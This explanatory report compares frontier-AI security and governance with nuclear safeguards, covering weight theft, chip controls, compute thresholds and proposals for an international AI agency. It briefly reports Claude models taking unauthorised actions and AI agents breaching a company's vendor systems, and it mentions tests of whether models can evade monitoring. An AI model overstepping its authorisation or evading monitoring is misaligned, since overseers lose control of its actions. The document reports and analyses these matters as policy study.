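On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room used by executives. According to investigators cited in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras elsewhere in the building had shown an engineer near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to use it. The company then put a camera in the room, and investigators say it recorded him checking behind the television.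 He was arrested on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The engineer, a Saudi national, has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. A court has since released him on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

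A microphone can pick up know-how, such as a better way to train a model, but not model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to give this know-how away. It is also spread across documents, code and employees' heads, so a company can't lock it in one place. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Google engineer with copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies.

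The other incident began outside the company. Cathedral, a security startup only months old, announced on 26 October that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other firms for sales, personnel and IT. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models among the data they reached. Anthropic says the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

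The two companies disagree about what this proves. Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral overstated the danger to national security. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that Anthropic also says Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. If so, the inner defences worked better than the headline suggests. But an attacker who can read internal messages learns who has access to the weights and whom to bribe or impersonate, which makes the weights easier to steal.

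### Why weights are harder to guard than plutonium

The engineer at Luch left a gap in the stock, even if nobody spotted it. Someone who copies weights leaves none, so the company has to catch the copying as it happens. It can't get the weights back afterwards either. RAND counts one known leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and both were irreversible. (None of this matters for models whose developers publish the weights on purpose.)

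Plutonium can sit in a vault for years, but a commercial model earns money only while it runs on many machines that answer customers over the internet. The size of a frontier model gives some protection, because the weights fill terabytes and a large transfer is conspicuous. If a company serves a one-terabyte model to a million users at once, sending each of them 200 bytes of text a second, a thief who could use all of that capacity would need 83 minutes to copy the weights out. A thief who used only 1% of it to avoid notice would need about six days. If the company instead kept an unreleased model of the same size on machines that could send out only 100 kilobytes a second in total, the theft would take almost four months. Limits on outgoing data are therefore among the most useful protections, but they work best for unreleased models.

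Nuclear plants and AI companies differ most in the attackers they have to defend against. American rules excuse nuclear plants from defending against an attack by a foreign government, because that is the armed forces' job. AI companies have to defend themselves largely alone against foreign governments, which are the most worrying potential thieves. RAND notes that most intrusions by such attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, so a company's failure to find a theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

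The nuclear method therefore transfers in part to AI. A government could describe the attackers and test companies' defenses against them, as it does for nuclear power plants. Insider controls carry over almost unchanged, so a company could, for example, require two people to approve any export of model weights. But while a nuclear operator can match its guards to a paramilitary force of known size, no private company can be expected to match a leading state's intelligence service without comparable help from its own government.

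### What stronger security costs

Security work takes people away from other work. After Claude models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams paused work on new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

A 2010 analysis of American research on anthrax and Ebola, by Dias and colleagues, gives some idea of the longer-term effects. It found that scientists published more papers after the new rules, but that each paper cost two to five times as much in grant money. The surge in funding after 2001 probably explains some of that increase. Even so, an AI company that expected a similar slowdown would be reluctant to accept it unless its rivals did too.

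Researchers outside the companies could lose more. Some safety research requires direct access to the weights, but every outside evaluator with an employee's access, as in Amodei's plan, is another potential insider threat. A company can also cite security when it would prefer not to be examined. Anthropic said it restricted its complete risk reports to a smaller group of employees because some of the contents are sensitive. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

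Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by vetting their own inspectors and giving them free access to the plant. The same approach could work for AI, though it would exclude many good researchers who are foreign nationals or don't want a security clearance. A vetted government team could also try to steal a dummy file of the same size as the real weights. The company would risk nothing valuable, and the regulator could publish whether the team succeeded without saying how.

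## Control of scarce inputs: nuclear material, synthetic DNA, quantum hardware and chips

AI model weights are hard to guard because a thief needs only a copy. The physical inputs to an AI model, a bomb or an engineered microbe may be easier to control, provided they are difficult to make and someone can track them. Governments have tried this longest with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and more recently with made-to-order DNA, quantum computers and AI chips.

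### How inspectors account for plutonium

For each nuclear material, the IAEA sets a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. It also estimates how quickly a government could turn the material into metal bomb parts, and aims to detect a loss within a similar time.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Time to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
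| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to three weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to three weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

The 8 kg figure is partly a convention. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that it is neither a critical mass nor the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes an earlier proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold. Moore calculates that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, which the agency can't easily afford.

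Inspectors check a plant's books much as an accountant checks a shop's stock:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, adds 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg. According to its records, 300 kg should remain. If staff measure 290 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for.

At most reactors, the difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount found should be exactly zero, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Accounting is harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to separate the plutonium. Staff there have to measure liquids and powders, some of which stick to the equipment, so the IAEA expects a non-zero difference even when nobody has taken anything.

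Measurement error can hide a bomb's worth of material. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity of 8 kg. If that 80 kg is one standard deviation and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years, they must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). If someone takes 8 kg, the alarm goes off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 263 kg.

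Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation in 1990 for the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan and got 246 kg, according to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). The plant's size is uncertain. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) gives a possible output of 8,000 kg a year, while Japanese utilities expected 6,600 kg, according to SRS Watch (2023). Even at the lower figure, the error is eight times the significant quantity. A history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, describes the same difficulty at a large plant in the United States in the late 1970s.

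Taking stock more often lets inspectors detect smaller losses. With a monthly balance, the plant handles about 667 kg between checks, and the smallest loss they can reliably detect falls to about 22 kg. But a full stocktake means stopping the plant and clearing out its equipment. An instrument that always reads slightly high will also repeat its error every month, so the errors don't cancel out. *Data*, from CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, points out that shortfalls that look harmless in any one year can add up to more than a significant quantity.

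Real plants have had large gaps in their plutonium accounts. By 1994 a Japanese fuel factory at Tokai had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, most of it apparently stuck inside its equipment. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open. After a campaign group made the gap public, the operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the figure to less than 10 kg. At the Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan admitted in 2003 to a cumulative difference of 206 kg, and later attributed all but 59 kg to waste and radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could have measured the waste precisely enough to confirm that explanation.

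The accounts can also reveal an accident. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium into a sealed part of the building. Several safety indicators were faulty, and the first warning came from the staff who kept the nuclear accounts. That warning came eight months after the leak began, although the operator had described its accounting as almost real-time.

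Inspectors therefore supplement measurement with tamper-evident seals on containers and cameras where material could leave. If the seal on a drum is intact, an inspector can trust last year's measurement of the plutonium inside. The Japanese government gives this answer to critics of the accounts, and it is reasonable. But the assurance depends on several imperfect checks together, and on inspectors being allowed to install the seals and cameras.

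### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists used to need a sample of a microbe to get its genes. Now they can order the DNA from a company that builds it from a sequence sent over the internet. In 2002 researchers in New York State showed the security risk by making infectious poliovirus from DNA they had ordered.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA check what each customer is ordering and who the customer is, because microbes multiply and so can't be controlled by counting them. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist decides whether it matters, since dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones. Staff also check that the customer works for a real institution and has a plausible reason for the order. The company can then fill the order, ask questions, refuse it or tell the authorities.

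Much of this screening is voluntary. Members of an industry consortium founded in 2009, which says it represents about 80% of world capacity, have agreed to screen orders. Companies outside it often charge less because they don't pay specialists to review orders. To close that gap, the United States required federally funded scientists to buy from companies that screened, under a framework that took effect in late April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

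At the start of 2026, no American law required every synthetic DNA company to screen its orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill early that year that would have the Commerce Department require screening. British screening guidance from 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory in the EU, but it has no legal force until the European Parliament and member governments adopt it.

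AI has exposed a weakness in the sequence check. A protein's function depends largely on its shape. AI design tools can propose a new sequence that should fold into almost the same shape as a known protein, and software that looks for familiar sequences may not recognise it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used such tools to redesign 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins. They ran the more than 70,000 resulting variants through four screening programs.

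The programs were good at spotting the natural versions but much less reliable with the redesigned ones, and one program flagged only 23% of them. After the researchers and the software's developers worked on a fix, the programs flagged 72% of the variants on average, and 97% of those that computer models rated most likely to work like the original protein. The 97% figure matters more because many of the other variants probably wouldn't work. However, the team didn't make any of the proteins, so the ratings are only predictions.

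The result is encouraging because it suggests developers can quickly repair screening software once somebody finds a flaw. It also strengthens the case for checking customers, which doesn't depend on recognising the sequence. The repair works only at companies that have installed it, so patchy legal requirements are probably a bigger problem than the remaining 3%.

### Quantum computers by qubit count and error rate

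In September 2024 the United States began to require a licence to export quantum computers above a certain level of performance. Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada adopted nearly identical limits. The limits combine the number of working physical qubits with the error rate of a basic two-qubit operation, because a machine with many qubits is of little use if it makes constant errors.

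| Physical qubits | Licence needed if the error rate is no higher than |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

Quantinuum's Helios machine, launched in November 2025, shows how arbitrary such steps can be. It has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08%, and needs no licence, but it would need one if it had two more qubits of the same quality. Google's Willow chip, with 105 qubits but an error rate of around 0.3%, is also outside the limits, although its error-correction result was one of the most important milestones towards a code-breaking machine.

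The governments haven't explained their figures, and several declined to when *New Scientist* asked in 2024. They may have started at 34 qubits because ordinary computers can still simulate a machine of that size. The simulation has to store 2³⁴ numbers, about 17 billion. At 16 bytes each, they take up roughly 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a large server. Each extra qubit doubles the memory needed, so 50 qubits would need about 18 million gigabytes.

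That may explain where a quantum computer stops being replaceable, but it doesn't explain where one becomes dangerous, since a machine with 2,000 qubits is still far too small to break today's encryption. Regulators have a case for acting early, because engineers learn from each generation how to build the next, and a licence rule introduced only once the first code-breaking machine exists would be too late. But they are restricting devices whose main uses may turn out to be in chemistry or materials, and making it harder for their own companies to sell abroad and work with foreign researchers.

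The size at which a quantum computer becomes dangerous also changes. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common form of RSA encryption would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025 Gidney reduced that estimate to under a million, mostly through better algorithms and error correction. Nuclear regulators could set limits for uranium more easily because physicists already knew what a bomb required.

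### Why AI chips are the easiest input to control

Developers of frontier AI need algorithms, data and computing power. Computing power depends on chips, which are physical objects, while algorithms and data are information that people can copy or carry in their heads. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes an influential account by Sastry and colleagues, which describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and its supply chain as very concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. A frontier data centre is also hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a town.

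The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The main measure of a chip's performance under the rules is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 (312 × 16), just over the limit of 4,800, and its H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia first sold versions for China that were just as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. When the government restricted those versions too in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400.

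The policy has since loosened. The government blocked the H20 in April 2025, then let Nvidia resume sales that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same score as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and more memory than the H100. A January 2026 rule let officials approve chips scoring up to 21,000 case by case, and capped the volume at half of what American customers buy. By then the government had moved from denying Chinese developers advanced chips to deciding how far behind to keep them.

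On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but exempts technology that is already public, and that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Most of this technology is know-how, which customs officers can't find by searching shipments, so the controls will depend heavily on companies reporting their own exports.

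### Missing chips

Export controls have not fully stopped AI chips from reaching China. Grunewald and Fist (2025), at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody has the records to narrow it. The US Commerce Department had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, a common route for the chips.

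Court cases give firmer evidence of how chips are smuggled, though not of how many. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The smugglers used false buyers, and staff in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A Chinese developer can also rent chips in another country's data centre instead of smuggling them, because American export rules mostly cover the shipment of chips and not their remote use.

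In principle, chips should be easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted exactly, like the numbered fuel assemblies at a reactor. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could investigate every missing chip without having to allow for measurement error. But the chip trade has no such list, and no one has the authority to check one.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international register that follows chips from factory to user, with identity checks on buyers. It also proposes that manufacturers build in controls, such as disabling a chip unless its owner renews a licence or preventing it from joining a cluster above a certain size. These controls would do the job of the IAEA's seals. The researchers concede that the controls aren't ready, and older chips without them would stay in use for years.

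### Thresholds based on training compute

Governments also use computing power to decide which models deserve scrutiny. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a developer has extra duties, such as testing a model or reporting on its risks. It doesn't forbid anything. For a standard language model, a developer can estimate the number in advance:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of text

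Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can therefore know before training starts that the model is likely to be covered, which no test of its abilities could show that early.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

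The higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, already looks out of date. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warning that a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss capable models. McCandlish says the threshold left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. Its advice is more credible because it expects the change to affect it more than most rivals, since it believes it trains more efficiently.

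One might instead regulate some measure of the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. In reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported Anthropic's figures and discussed the measure's advantages and drawbacks.

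The main drawback is that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used to make this point. The index score combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
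| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan worries that such a limit would also push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Anthropic would rather combine a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. All three measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does. But they require a trained model or access to the company, so they can't replace the early warning that counting operations gives.

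### Whether chips are like uranium

People who want to control chips often compare them with uranium, which the Stimson Center calls "the world's most regulated material". Both are physical, hard to make and essential to the product. But physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb. Although skilled designers can use less than beginners, which is one reason people dispute the 8 kg figure, the critical mass of plutonium has not changed since 1945. By contrast, the amount of computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling.

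Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computing needed to match one well-known image-recognition result fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Language models seem to have improved faster. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They estimated how much capability rises with extra computing from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. They credited better algorithms and data with the improvement at the frontier that extra computing did not explain.

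The central estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 36). The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no fall to fiftyfold a year, mainly because the results for the three Llama families differ so much. The table converts these rates into H100 chips, assuming each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

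| Yearly fall | Operations needed after two years | Chips for a 100-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | about 29,000 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 800 |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10²² | about 12 |

The chip equivalent of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material may be shrinking from enough to fill a large data centre to enough to fill a few rooms. A register accurate enough to reveal the loss of 29,000 chips might well not reveal the loss of 800. If smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, that was enough for almost five runs of the largest size in the table, or about 170 of the middle size.

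backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such plan is to publish advances in algorithms, assuming that inspectors watch every cluster big enough to use them. If much smaller clusters are enough, publishing the advances would help secret projects.

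The best reply is that frontier models still need scarce hardware. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so the strongest could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that one of them took 3 × 10²⁶. If better methods have since cut the requirement threefold, matching that model would still take 10²⁶, and matching its successor would take more. These are an outsider's guesses, but Anthropic also wouldn't spend as much as it does on computing if a few hundred chips could keep it at the frontier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

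AI developers spend much of their money on experiments and serving customers, which a count of operations in the final training run leaves out. Chip controls still limit both. A developer short of chips can run fewer experiments, so it finds fewer of the improvements that would let it manage with less compute. McCandlish likewise says that compute remains an important basis of AI research, even though algorithms account for much of the recent progress.

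Chip controls therefore cause a delay that can be estimated. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can train a model equal to theirs about 15 months later. If it falls only twofold a year, the delay is more than three years. That may be long enough to repair software that the new model can attack, or to improve DNA screening. But the delay is temporary, and a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere.

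Thresholds go out of date at the same rate. At sixfold a year, Anthropic's proposed cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset only about 15 months of progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the number regularly, lowering it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before. The EU's law already lets the European Commission change the EU threshold without going back to the full Parliament. But each cut brings in more developers and more harmless models. Cutting at this rate would bring the threshold to about 10²³ operations within four years, a level that university groups and small companies can reach.

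## International inspection and the proposal of an atomic agency for AI

Inspectors can count fuel assemblies or chips only where a government lets them in. Governments started with a far bolder plan, which failed, and took about fifty years to agree on the inspection rights the IAEA has today.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A panel of government advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, considered how to stop other countries from building them and concluded that inspection alone would fail. If each country ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with the product. The panel proposed instead that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants. This would make inspection much easier, because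 anyone else who enriched uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their reason.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that no country should use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violating it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

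President Eisenhower made a smaller proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Governments would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful use. Röhrlich, a historian, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay on AI regulation, that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons, but also to draw public attention away from the military atom and shape the new world order. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA. Little uranium ever passed through it, because suppliers preferred to sell directly. At first its inspectors checked only particular plants and shipments.

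The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 greatly expanded inspection. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them. All other members promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Only those four and the original five have nuclear weapons today. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, give inspectors and intelligence agencies much of the credit for this small number, but add that their work was feasible because fissile material is hard to get and the plants that make it are hard to hide.

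### What Iraq hid

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered that it had been secretly enriching uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA had visited regularly. The IAEA's inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared, but not the other buildings on the site. Inspectors using this method could confirm that a government had not diverted its declared material, but not that it had declared everything.

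The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must also describe its uranium mines, its centrifuge workshops and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit places where the country has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site.

More than 140 countries have the protocol in force, but accepting it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Governments tend to accept inspectors when they want something in return. In September 2026, Saudi Arabia was preparing to give inspectors wider powers after reaching a civil nuclear agreement with the United States, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program*.

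### From a declaration to the Security Council

An inspection begins with the government sending the IAEA a list of the type, quantity, form and location of its nuclear material. Inspectors then visit to compare the list with what is there, and leave seals and cameras behind. They may also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which a laboratory can test for particles of enriched uranium too small to see.

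In 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency wiped surfaces in a Tehran workshop with cloths and found traces of highly enriched uranium. Iran had said that it used no nuclear material there, and had recently refitted the building. It then said the particles had come from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts, an explanation the agency later judged largely plausible. The traces proved that Iran's earlier account was incomplete, but not that Iran had made bomb-grade uranium.

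Analysts in Vienna then check the inspectors' findings against other evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information: what the government reports, what inspectors collect, and other sources, such as news, satellite images and tips from other governments. One database gathers public reports twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and an analyst responsible for each country confirms or discards them. About once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each country. A false declaration has to be consistent with all three streams, which is harder than deceiving inspectors during a visit.

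If inspectors find a discrepancy, the IAEA asks for an explanation and more access. If that fails, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that 13 of the board's 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and that members elect the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The IAEA can't punish a country itself, but the board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

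International nuclear enforcement can be slow. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear sites in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in early 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December, about four years after the exposure. With the same delay, an AI agency would now be acting on violations from before the release of ChatGPT.

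The North Korean case shows a different weakness. In 1992 the IAEA's own laboratory work suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. The Council imposed no sanctions for years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

### The treaty without inspectors

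Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but no one inspects them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Other governments learned its full scale only when scientists defected around 1990.

In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection system. Under the draft, governments would have declared their vaccine plants and most secure laboratories, international inspectors would have visited some of them, and any member could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that a weapons programme could easily hide from such visits, and that inspectors might learn the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories.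 In December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year.

The American objections had some merit. A tank that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, and staff can sterilise it within hours and later regrow the culture from a single tube. But chemical plants are dual-use too, and 193 countries let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspect theirs. Its founders modelled it on the IAEA and designed procedures that let a host cover sensitive equipment while still answering the inspectors' questions. Membership did not stop Syria, which joined in 2013, from using chemical weapons again and obstructing inspectors, and the other members suspended some of its rights.

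Current proposals for biology are more modest than the 2001 draft. A working group that members set up in 2022 has discussed a scientific advisory body, help for poorer countries, and ways to check compliance. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how the system would work, and no software can make up for the lack of a right to enter laboratories.

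Negotiators on AI would face the same objection about commercial secrets. An inspector who examines a frontier model closely enough to judge its dangers may learn how the company trained it.

### Three kinds of atomic agency for AI

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" mean quite different things by it.

| Version | What the agency would do | Closest precedent | What governments would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
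| Standards body | Write rules for testing and security, and check that national regulators apply them | IAEA safety standards, civil aviation rules | Some freedom to set their own rules |
| Inspector | Track chips, visit data centres and audit models | IAEA inspection of nuclear material | Secrecy about their largest AI projects |
| Holder of dangerous capability | Build the most powerful models itself, while members agree not to | The Baruch Plan | The right to build such models at home |

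OpenAI's best-known proposal for international inspection is *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023 by its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It argued that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI far beyond human ability. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released and secured their models. Smaller projects would stay outside its authority, and individual countries would decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. The proposal also suggested that companies could start voluntarily.

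The third version goes much further. Wasil and colleagues cite several proposals for a joint international project that would do certain kinds of advanced AI development in one place, with safety as its main aim. This could avoid a race, because no member would have a rival project to beat. But leading countries would have to hand over their most valuable technology, as Baruch asked in 1946, and they seem no more willing to do so today. Concentrating development in one place also means that a security failure there could let a thief take the world's most dangerous model.

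*Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* (Kop, 2025) proposes an agency for both quantum technology and AI. The agency would enforce common global rules, try to prevent a quantum arms race, use inspections to stop dual-use systems from spreading, and perhaps oversee a UN quantum treaty. Kop also wants shared research centres like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and warns that unilateral export controls divide the world. The IAEA similarly combines promotion of nuclear technology with inspection.

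The case for inspection is weaker for quantum computers than for AI, because any country can protect itself from code-breaking by switching to new encryption, without waiting for a treaty. Systems that combine quantum computing with AI could change this, but none yet poses a comparable danger.

### Whether AI is too unlike nuclear technology

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis rejected the idea of an atomic agency for AI soon after OpenAI proposed it. They pointed out that a bomb needs special materials that inspectors can detect even in tiny traces, while AI is software that people can copy and use for almost anything. They also found "no hard scientific evidence" that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. They worried that talk of catastrophe distracted governments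 from harm that AI was already doing, especially to minorities and people in poorer countries.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that preventing a country from getting its first nuclear weapon is worth enormous effort because even a crude one transforms its strategic position. AI becomes more useful by degrees, and a model slightly behind the best is good enough for most military and commercial purposes. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. In AI, chips come closest to meeting that condition, but people already smuggle them and Chinese firms may learn to make their own. They concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they consider the concept unproven.

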